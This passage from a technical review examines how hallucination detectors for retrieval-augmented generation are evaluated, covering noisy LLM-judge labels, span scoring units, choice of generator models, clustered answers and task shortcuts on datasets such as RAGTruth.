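- **Dissenting worker:** one annotator's votes replace the final labels wherever they differ, and further annotators follow until enough labels are wrong. This imitates poor training.
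- **Dissenting label:** votes that differed from the final label replace it at random, whoever cast them. This imitates poor quality control.
- **Random flips:** labels change at random.

They give the noise level as 15% throughout, but the judge's labels are only 74.9% accurate, so about a quarter of them are wrong. The table compares each detector's true F1, on the clean labels, with its measured F1 on the noisy ones:

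| Detector | True F1 | LLM judge | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.694 | – | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.607 |
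| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

The judge with three examples has a true F1 of 0.692, but it appears to score 0.929 when another judge provides the labels. The test is circular because the two judges use nearly the same prompt and make many of the same mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that both were wrong on about 22% of the answers, and the test counts these shared mistakes as successes. The plain judge has no score in that column, apparently because the labels are its own verdicts and it would score 1.

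The judge's labels also distort the ranking. Measured against clean labels, SelfCheckGPT has the highest accuracy of the five detectors (0.757) and the judge with the optimised prompt has the lowest (0.718). Measured against the judge's labels, SelfCheckGPT's accuracy is 0.747 and the optimised judge's is 0.913.

Besides shared mistakes, a higher base rate also tends to raise F1. The judge labels about 48% of the answers as hallucinated, while the true share is 35%. This probably explains why the fine-tuned model's F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.708 even though its accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.685.

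Randomly flipping labels lowers every detector's F1 by 0.04 to 0.09, while using the dissenting worker's labels hardly changes the scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators mostly disagree about hard answers, on which the detectors also err in both directions, so the effects cancel out. This explanation fits the dissenting-worker results better than the dissenting-label results, where every detector's score fell by 0.03 to 0.06.

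Chen and colleagues also chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model to maximise F1 on the test labels. This makes both detectors look somewhat better than they would in use, where nobody knows the right labels.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained detectors on noisy labels and tested them on clean ones. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.632 and 0.643 with the three schemes in which noise depends on the answer, as a judge's or an annotator's mistakes do, and to 0.631 with random flips. These results do not really support the introduction's claim that answer-dependent noise harms detection significantly, unlike random noise. When they discuss the results, Chen and colleagues say that they see no significant difference.

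The accuracy results partly support their claim. Accuracy was 0.732 after training on random flips and between 0.684 and 0.701 with the other schemes. But they tuned the thresholds for F1, not accuracy, and the test set has only 645 answers.

### Scores for words, claims, sentences and answers

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score depends on the unit of text that it covers. Suppose that a generator writes this about the Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890:

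> It opened in 1898 and carries two railway tracks.

An annotator marks only "1898", while a detector flags the whole sentence. The detector's score can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Unit | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character | 49 | 4 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Word | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Claim | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
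| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The claim score also depends on how the sentence is divided. If "carries railway tracks" and "there are two tracks" count as separate claims, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example, in which one prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00 depending on the annotation unit and the metric usually used with it.

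RAGTruth's official span metric is computed over characters, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026). Yu and colleagues also score by character and pool the counts across all answers, so missing a 40-character hallucination lowers recall ten times as much as missing a wrong four-digit year. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART has an F1 of 0.845 at the answer level but only 0.475 at the character level, partly because it often marks whole sentences.

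The scoring unit can change which detector ranks higher. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a single prompt that asked for the hallucinated spans directly. It had a higher F1 than LettuceDetect when scored on whole answers (0.727 against 0.371), but a lower F1 when scored on characters (0.081 against 0.235). GPT-4o mini would be the better choice for deciding which answers a person should check, and LettuceDetect for highlighting the suspicious words.

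Researchers can easily turn span predictions into a verdict on the whole answer, but going from larger units to smaller ones requires guesswork. *CORTEX* (2026) tests a detector that labels tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. HalluRAG has only sentence labels, so *CORTEX* marks every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If each word were one token, a detector that flagged only "1898" in the sentence about the bridge would then have a recall of 1/9, even though it flagged exactly the word that was wrong.

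### Where a span begins and ends

Annotators who agree about an error often mark different words, such as "1898" and "opened in 1898". To measure how much this matters, Belikova and Rykov used the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, which keeps each annotator's spans separate, though it isn't a closed-domain dataset. It has 154 answers with about 11 annotators each. Among the pairs of annotations that differed, 22% had the same number of spans, with one person's spans lying inside the other's.

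Belikova and Rykov treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's spans against two references built from the other annotators' spans. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union reference contains those that at least one marked.

They compared existing metrics with one of their own, Span Coverage F1, which accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely within a reference span. If $P$ is the set of predicted spans and $G$ the set of reference spans, then

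$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{p \in P : \exists g \in G,\ p \subseteq g\}|}{|P|}, \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{g \in G : \exists p \in P,\ p \subseteq g\}|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{Span Coverage } F_1 = \frac{2P_{\text{cov}}R_{\text{cov}}}{P_{\text{cov}}+R_{\text{cov}}}$$

$P_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of predicted spans that lie inside a reference span, and $R_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference spans that contain a predicted one. If the reference is "opened in 1898" and the detector marks "1898", both scores are 1. If the two phrases are swapped, both scores are 0, and F1 is defined as 0.

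The results below also include character IoU, which divides the number of characters marked in both the prediction and the reference by the number marked in either, and DetEval-1D, a metric adapted from text detection in images. For a simple match, DetEval-1D requires the prediction to cover at least 80% of the reference span. The last column shows the result for a detector that marks just one character in each reference span.

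| Metric | Majority | Union | One character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

When scored against the spans marked by the majority, individual annotators have an exact span F1 of only 0.288, so a detector with a similar score on this dataset may be locating errors about as well as a person does. Against the union of ten other people's spans, the exact score falls to 0.071, because hardly anyone marks the same boundaries as all ten combined.

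Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 with the majority reference to 0.750 with the union. This increase does not show that the metric is better, because any span that fits inside the majority reference also fits inside the union. Span Coverage F1 is useful when annotators have marked wide regions and a detector should get credit for finding the exact words at fault. But it does not measure how much of the region the detector found. In the one-character test, the detector marks only 3.1% of the hallucinated text on average and still gets a perfect score. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with character F1 or IoU when the extent of the error matters.

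## Choosing the language models whose answers are tested

A detector's score also depends on which models wrote the answers. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in about half of its answers and GPT-4 in about one in twenty. In a dataset that mixes such models, most of the hallucinations come from the weaker ones, so a detector can score well just by recognising which model wrote an answer.

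### Giving every generator the same prompts

RAGTruth has a paired design, in which all six generators answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap between the hallucination rates of GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues used the same design for FaithBench, which has 66 passages with ten summaries each, one per model.

The wording of RAGTruth's prompts differs slightly between models. Also, giving the models the same questions makes their full sets of answers comparable, but not their errors, because the models don't hallucinate on the same set of questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 48 of the 989 questions, probably some of the hardest, while Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 510. If a detector misses more of GPT-4's errors, the cause could be the way GPT-4 writes or the questions on which it hallucinated. Comparing the two models only on questions where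 both hallucinated would rule out the second cause, but there are at most 48 such questions.

The way researchers select prompts can also favour some generators over others. Chen and colleagues used one commercial model's answers to choose TRIVIA+'s questions, selecting those it was likely to get wrong. This probably makes that model look worse relative to the other two generators. It still had the lowest hallucination rate, so its real lead may be larger than the results show.

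### Generators from 2023 and 2024

RAGTruth's answers come from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. As of December 2026, all six models are more than three years old and several generations behind current models. They come from three developers, and the four open models produced 89% of the hallucinated answers across all tasks. A detector's pooled score on RAGTruth therefore depends mainly on how well it finds errors made by Llama-2 and Mistral-7B.

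Bao and colleagues criticised earlier datasets for relying on a few outdated models. Their dataset, FaithBench, covers ten models from eight families: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Command-R and Mistral-7B. From most families they took the smallest model of the latest generation, because more people use the cheap versions. This is reasonable, but it leaves out many of the strongest models of the time. The selection was current in October 2024 and is now about two years out of date.

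Newer datasets don't necessarily contain answers from newer models. TRIVIA+ came out in May 2026, but its newest generators are from 2024. Chen and colleagues call generator diversity a moving target, and for legal reasons they can't name their commercial model, so nobody else can rerun it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines existing collections of human-labelled spans from several tasks and acknowledges that some of the errors differ significantly from those of modern models. VeriGray, a summarisation dataset by Ding and colleagues, is an exception because it includes human-labelled summaries by GPT-5, a 2025 model. But it has only 412 summaries, and labelled closed-domain answers from 2026 models are scarcer still. The detectors are much more up to date. For example, Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge answers by Mistral-7B.

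One reason for the shortage is the amount of annotation required. To find 100 hallucinated answers at the rates in RAGTruth's question-answering part, annotators would have to read about 200 answers from Llama-2-7B but about 2,060 from GPT-4.

Using old models is a problem if newer ones make different kinds of errors. Bao and colleagues assume that models hallucinate differently because of their training, architecture and size. That is plausible, but testing it requires labelled answers from the newer models. A sensible compromise would be to keep one or two old models, so that results remain comparable over time, and to add new models' answers to the same prompts, labelled under the same rules.

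### A detector that knows only the author

Suppose that a detector ignores the question, the context and the content of the answer. It identifies only the generator, and its score for an answer is that generator's overall hallucination rate. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, this gives:

| Generator | Hallucinated | Clean | Score | Clean answers outranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 941 | 0.05 | 470.5 |
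| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75 | 914 | 0.08 | 1,398 |
| Llama-2-70B | 320 | 669 | 0.32 | 2,189.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 378 | 611 | 0.38 | 2,829.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 399 | 590 | 0.40 | 3,430 |
| Llama-2-7B | 510 | 479 | 0.52 | 3,964.5 |

The last column counts how many clean answers each hallucinated answer outranks, with a tie counting as half. A hallucinated answer from Llama-2-70B outranks the 1,855 clean answers from the two OpenAI models and ties with 669 clean answers from Llama-2-70B itself, which makes 2,189.5. Multiplying this column by the number of hallucinated answers and dividing by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

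$$\frac{48 \times 470.5 + 75 \times 1398 + \dots + 510 \times 3964.5}{1730 \times 4204} \approx 0.73$$

This is a new calculation from the counts that Niu and colleagues published. The counts add up to 1,730 hallucinated answers, six more than their paper's total for the task, but the difference is too small to matter. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested two detectors on the test portion of this task and measured an AUROC of about 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.83 for a plain LLM judge.

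The author-only detector gives every answer from the same generator the same score, so its AUROC within any one generator is exactly 0.50. Its pooled AUROC is higher because 86% of the pairs compare answers from different generators, where it helps to know that Llama-2-7B hallucinates more than GPT-4. F1 has the same weakness. Flagging every answer from the four open models and none from OpenAI's models gives an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.45 for flagging every answer.

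A trained detector can pick up clues to which language model wrote an answer, such as the answer's length or a stock opening phrase, although no serious detector is designed to use them. These clues are useless in a product that runs on one model, and a company that uses several models already knows which one wrote each answer.

Another experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that their fine-tuned detector does more than recognise which model wrote an answer. For each of 450 test inputs, they took answers from two models with similar hallucination rates and kept the one in which the detector found fewer hallucinated spans. GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated on 10.9% of these inputs and GPT-4 on 9.3%, so a detector that only recognised the model could do no better than 9.3%, by always choosing GPT-4's answer. The detector's choices had a rate of 5.6%. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which hallucinated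 on 51.8% and 57.6% of the inputs, choosing answers this way reduced the rate to 41.1%.

Researchers should report scores for each generator separately, along with the number of hallucinated answers behind each score. If they need a single figure, they can count only pairs of answers from the same generator. With $h_i$ hallucinated and $c_i$ clean answers from generator $i$, that is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i c_i\,\text{AUROC}_i}{\sum_i h_i c_i}$$

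The author-only detector scores 0.50 on this measure. But GPT-4 has so few errors that it gets only 4% of the weight, so the separate scores are still necessary.

Precision also needs to be reported separately for each model, because it depends on the base rate of hallucination. A detector with the sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 used earlier would have a precision of 0.86 on Llama-2-7B's answers but only 0.22 on GPT-4's.

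### Whether one signal works for every generator

More seriously, a signal of hallucination in one model's answers may be a signal of accuracy in another's. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports such a reversal on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Its method converts the question, each passage and each longer sentence of the answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It links a passage to a sentence if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. An answer gets a high score if most of its sentences have links, so hallucinated answers should score lower.

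Hallucinated answers scored lower than clean ones for the three Llama-2 models, but slightly higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B. Shen's explanation is that Llama-2 tends to drift away from the passages, while the GPT models stay close to the passages' wording even when they add something unsupported. In one example, Llama-2-13B brings up a SIM card that no passage mentions, and the answer gets the lowest possible score. In another, GPT-4 explains how to clean under a laptop keyboard and adds a step that the passages don't support, but the answer otherwise follows them so closely that it gets the highest possible score.

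The examples are convincing, but the statistics are weak. The average gaps between clean and hallucinated answers range from −0.038 to +0.029 on a scale that spans more than one point. At the hallucination rates Shen reports, the test portion would contain only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and eleven from GPT-3.5-turbo. Shen tried five similarity thresholds, and the full split between the two groups appears only at 0.4. At 0.6 and 0.7, hallucinated answers score lower for all six models, as they should.

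Shen also reports that reversing the scores for the GPT models and Mistral-7B raises the pooled AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669, and concludes that the pooled figure was low because opposite signals cancelled out. But the AUROC within the GPT and Mistral group was 0.509, and reversing all of that group's scores can only change it to 0.491. The AUROC within the Llama-2 group stays at 0.524. The gain must therefore come from pairs with one answer from each group, and the Llama-2 models hallucinate more often. On the full question-answering data, a detector that used only whether a Llama-2 model wrote the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.65, so the "corrected" score may reflect little more than which group wrote each answer. This is another reason to follow Shen's recommendation to report results for each model.

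### Six answers to one prompt

RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers respond to only 450 prompts, with six answers per prompt. We learn less from six answers to one prompt than from six answers to different prompts, because generators often make the same mistake. *LEMON* describes a RAGTruth case whose context is a record for The Lark, a Santa Barbara restaurant that closes on Mondays. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it opens every day. A detector that misreads the opening hours will probably miss both errors. Labeling mistakes can also repeat, because RAGTruth's annotators saw all six answers on one page and could repeat a misreading of the context across them.

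Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each prompt has $m$ answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for two answers to the same prompt, then

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by $D$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\rho$ is 0.2. With six answers per prompt, $D$ is 2, and the 2,700 test answers count as 1,350 independent answers. If a detector is right on 80% of the 900 question-answering test answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, and the corrected margin is 3.7 points. If $\rho$ were 1, the six answers to each prompt would count as one.

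If two models tend to hallucinate on the same prompts, testing both on one shared set of prompts gives a more precise comparison than using separate sets, because the difference between their hallucination rates varies less from sample to sample.

The formula applies to averages such as accuracy. For F1 or AUROC, it is easier to resample the data by prompt:

1. Draw 450 prompts at random from the 450 in the test set, allowing repeats.
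2. Take all six answers for each prompt drawn, as many times as the prompt occurs.
3. Calculate the detector's score on this sample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two detectors, researchers can score both on each sample and look at the range of the differences. Drawing single answers instead of prompts would make the ranges too narrow.

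How researchers divide prompts between the training and test sets also matters. If five answers about The Lark are in the training set and the sixth is in the test set, a detector can learn from the five that "Monday to Sunday" is wrong and recognise the error without checking the record. Niu and colleagues avoided this by choosing 150 inputs per task for the test set and keeping all the answers to each input together.

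RAGTruth has no official development set, so researchers make their own from the training data to choose thresholds and decide when to stop training. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* uses 800 randomly drawn examples for development and another 1,000 for setting a threshold. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) sets aside 15% of the training data, keeping the share of hallucinated examples equal in both parts. If researchers split the data by answer rather than by prompt, nearly every answer set aside will have at least one other answer to the same prompt in the training set. With a 15% split, the chance that the other five answers are all set aside too is $0.15^5$, or less than one in 10,000. The final test scores remain valid because the official test prompts are separate, but the development scores will be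 too high and may lead researchers to pick the wrong threshold or train for too long.

Splitting by document is safest, because the same text can appear under two prompts. *LEMON* found one such duplicate in RAGTruth's summarisation training data.

### Reading a closed model's answers with an open one

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote a third of RAGTruth's answers, but OpenAI has not released their weights, so researchers can't record the models' activations. To use a white-box detector on these answers, researchers run the prompt and the finished answer through an open model and record its activations instead.

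A detector gets a different signal when it uses an open model's probabilities instead of those of the model that wrote the answer. Suppose GPT-4 writes "1898" when "1890" was almost as probable. GPT-4's own probabilities would show how close the two were. An open model that is given the finished answer computes its own probabilities, which may be low for "1898" because the context gives another year, or just because the open model would have phrased the sentence differently.

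Using a different model from the one that wrote the answer seems to hurt detection less than one might expect. *LUMINA*'method, which needs no training, measures how much a model's predictions change when random documents replace the retrieved ones, and how late in the network the predictions settle. *LUMINA* tests it with six open models on RAGTruth answers from seven generators, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, which was not in the original dataset. Llama-2-7B detected errors in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did, and its performance was stable across generators. Since an outside model can't reveal how much GPT-4 relied on the documents, much of the useful signal must come from the answer and the context themselves.

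Two other results support this. According to Itkin, the AUROC of another detector, RagtStacking, varied by only 2.3 points between open models whose sizes differed by a factor of 18. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.933 on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe on Llama-3.1-8B itself had 0.910. That comparison covers only 224 answers, all open-domain. Still, a larger model that reads the answer may be more useful for detection than the smaller model that wrote it.

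### Leaving one generator out of training

New language models appear faster than researchers can label their answers, so a detector often has to work on models whose answers were not in its training data. A leave-one-model-out test measures how well it does this. Researchers train the detector on answers from all models but one, test it on answers from the remaining model, and repeat the process until they have left out each model once. The test prompts must also be absent from the training data, or the detector may recognise errors from other models' answers to the same prompts.

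Itkin ran this test on RAGTruth with a small network that labels each word. The network uses the overlap between answer and context, the output of an entailment model, and word probabilities from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that reads every answer. Its AUROC fell by 3.8%, from 0.840 with all six generators to an average of about 0.81 on generators left out of training. Even this small drop may be an overestimate, because the 0.840 comes from pooled answers, where differences between generators can raise the score, while each left-out score covers a single generator. A better baseline would be a detector trained on all six generators and tested on the same left-out answers.

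That detector always processes text with the same outside models. A probe trained on one model's activations is much harder to transfer to another's. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of trained detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. All three performed well on the model whose activations they were trained on and close to chance on the other two.

*LEMON* helps to explain why by comparing attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For the word "Sunday" in the answers about The Lark, one head in Llama-2-7B gave a strong signal, but the head in the same position in Mistral-7B gave almost none. Across all 1,024 positions, the correlation between the two models was 0.04. For 104 hallucinated words that both models had used, the correlation never exceeded 0.19. A probe that relies on a head in one model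 therefore learns nothing useful about the head in the same position in another.

The detector proposed in *LEMON* treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable, so it doesn't depend on their order. It also uses the probabilities that the generator assigned to its words. The researchers ran a leave-one-model-out test with six generators. Three were from RAGTruth, and the other three were Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had each new model answer RAGTruth's prompts once, and another model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked the hallucinated spans. The scores below are AUROCs for short stretches of text, averaged over the three tasks:

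| Generator left out | Labels | LEMON | Word probabilities | Probe on activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | human | 0.749 | 0.578 | 0.529 |
| Llama-2-13B | human | 0.755 | 0.523 | 0.525 |
| Mistral-7B | human | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.510 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.662 | 0.616 | 0.493 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.663 | 0.611 | 0.522 |

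LEMON does best on all six, but its average lead over plain word probabilities is 0.137 for the generators with human labels and 0.054 for the others. The new models may be harder to check, or their labels may be worse. In samples of 30 answers per task, Qwen2.5-32B flagged something in 13 summaries, 28 answers to questions and all 30 business overviews. Some flags were wrong, such as those on ingredients that a recipe listed. The new models' answers were also limited to 256 tokens, which cut off most of their answers to questions. On that task, LEMON's average AUROC is 0.83 for the old generators and 0.69 for the new ones, while on summaries it is 0.69 and 0.64. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because the overviews also had many false flags and the gap there is only 0.02.

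Adding models whose answers are marked by a different labeller undoes part of the benefit of a paired design, in which every model answers the same prompts, because a difference in scores can then come from the models or from the labels. A team extending RAGTruth should have the new labeller also mark some of the old answers, to measure the difference between the two sets of labels.

The left-out generators in this test were also not entirely new to the detector. The six models form three pairs from the same developers, so when Llama-2-7B was left out, Llama-2-13B was still in the training data. LEMON's two best scores are for these two models. Leaving out both members of a pair would better test how the detector handles a new model family.

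*LEMON* comes closer to that with ten further models, some from families absent from training. Its average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for word probabilities, although it did worse than word probabilities on Phi-4-mini. These answers came from open-domain datasets, so both the task and the generator changed.

A detector trained on one model's answers can lose the benefit of that training when both the model and the dataset change. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tested a detector that doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the answers. The researchers trained it on answers from Gemma, Llama or Ministral and tested it on answers from another of the three. It detected hallucinations better than the second model's own confidence did in 17 of 18 tests on the same dataset, but was no better on average when the dataset also changed.

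## Shortcuts in the data and failure on other datasets

A shortcut is a feature that predicts an answer's label but has no bearing on whether the context supports the answer. One shortcut is which model wrote the answer, and the task can be another. In RAGTruth, business overviews are more than twice as likely as other answers to contain a hallucination, so a detector can score well just by recognizing overview prompts. The detector loses that advantage on data without the shortcut.

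### Guessing from the task alone

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, built a classifier that uses only this shortcut, labeling every business overview as hallucinated and every other answer as clean. They compared its score with the published scores of three white-box detectors. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a probe on a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. A semantic entropy probe (SEP) uses hidden states to predict how much the meaning of the model's answer would vary if it answered again.

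The third detector is ReDeEP. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, start from the idea that a model hallucinates when it draws too little on the context and too much on the knowledge in its own weights. For each token $t$ of the answer, ReDeEP calculates two scores:

$$E_t = \cos(\bar{x}_{\text{context}},\, x_t), \qquad P_t = \mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

ReDeEP calculates the context score $E_t$ for one attention head. It averages the last-layer vectors of the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights, then measures how similar the average is to the answer token's vector. It calculates the knowledge score $P_t$ for one feed-forward layer, where models seem to store facts. It estimates the model's next-word probabilities before and after the layer and measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Low context scores and high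 knowledge scores point to a hallucination. One version of ReDeEP works on single tokens and the other on longer chunks.

These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth's test answers with all three tasks pooled:

| Generator | Guess from task | SEP | SAPLMA | ReDeEP (token) | ReDeEP (chunk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
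| Llama-3-8B | 0.728 | 0.700 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |

ReDeEP's lead over the guess is never more than 0.034, and SAPLMA always does slightly worse than the guess.

The guess does so well because of how AUROC treats pooled data. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts for Llama-2-7B's 450 test answers:

| Task | Hallucinated | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business overviews | 123 | 27 |
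| Questions | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |

For a yes-or-no guess, AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinated answers it flags and the share of clean answers it leaves alone:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{123}{226} + \frac{197}{224}\right) \approx 0.71$$

The guess, like the author-only detector within one generator, has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 within any one task. But 73% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one clean answer come from two different tasks, and its AUROC on those pairs is 0.79. The token version of ReDeEP has an AUROC of 0.80 on pairs from different tasks and only 0.55 on pairs from the same task. Nearly all of this detector's apparent skill therefore comes from ranking overviews above other answers.

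Dubanowska and colleagues also tested three detectors of their own on Llama-2-7B's hidden states: a linear probe, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and a classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Their results for each task are:

| Detector | Questions | Overviews | Summaries | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
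| ReDeEP (token) | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

ReDeEP scored 0.395 on overviews, which looks worse than chance but could be sampling noise, since only 27 of the overviews were clean. It scored 0.668 on Llama-2-13B's overviews. The simple linear probe beat the more elaborate ReDeEP and SAPLMA on all three tasks.

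Another probe perfectly distinguished overviews from the other tasks using Llama-2-7B's activations, probably because only the overview prompts contain JSON. The task is therefore easy to identify from the activations, but this does not show that ReDeEP or SAPLMA uses that information. The evidence behind ReDeEP may also partly reflect differences between overviews and other kinds of text. Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones, but they pooled answers from all tasks.

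Pooling tasks also raises the scores of black-box detectors. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured a pooled AUROC of 0.663 for MiniCheck on RAGTruth, but between 0.490 and 0.605 within single tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues don't consider this a fault in RAGTruth itself. Niu and colleagues reported their results by task, and the problem arises when later studies publish only a pooled score.

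### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested whether the detectors work on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD contains reference answers written by people, so they had each language model answer the questions and used Llama-3-70B to judge its answers against the references. The AUROCs for Llama-2-7B were:

| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
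| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

Of the detectors with scores in both columns, the three that learn from labels fall to chance or below. ReDeEP was already near chance on SQuAD, even when tuned there. In the opposite direction, probes trained on SQuAD scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on RAGTruth. Linear probes also failed to transfer between RAGTruth's tasks, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

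ReDeEP doesn't learn from labels in the usual way, but researchers have to choose which heads and layers to use and how to weight them. For Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another set of labelled RAG answers, was 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. The drop on RAGTruth was much smaller, from 0.754 with settings chosen on RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings chosen on Dolly, but these are pooled scores, which the task shortcut can keep high.

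The failure on SQuAD may be less complete than it looks, for two reasons. First, RAGTruth's annotators labeled answers by whether the context supports them, while Llama-3-70B labeled SQuAD answers by whether they match a reference. An answer that repeats the wrong sentence of the passage is supported but doesn't match. Second, the AUROCs for the linear probe and the random forest are almost always equal to their average recall over the two labels, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Calculated that way, the AUROC of a probe that gives nearly every SQuAD answer the same verdict is about 0.5, even if its scores still rank hallucinated answers above clean ones. The linear probe's low F1 of 0.33 fits this explanation. SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.552 does seem to come from scores, so at least one transfer really failed.

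The result also agrees with that of Ridder and Schilling, whose HalluRAG probes did little better than chance on RAGTruth. Performance can even drop between two parts of the same dataset. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested detectors for two medical language models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts. Detectors trained on its automatically generated questions scored 0.95 and 0.94 on other questions of that kind, but 0.74 and 0.73 on expert-labelled questions. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that current detectors based on a model's internals are unlikely to generalise, though they don't rule out that a new method could.

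### A baseline that compares wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for shortcuts on a larger scale, using 22 detection methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets. It tested all the methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested four methods on two datasets for each of the other 11 models. The paper divides the datasets into two groups. It says that in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one, and that in RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely and somebody labelled the answer afterwards.

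To measure how much the wording gives away, they use a baseline called TxtEmb, which never looks inside a model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\, \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

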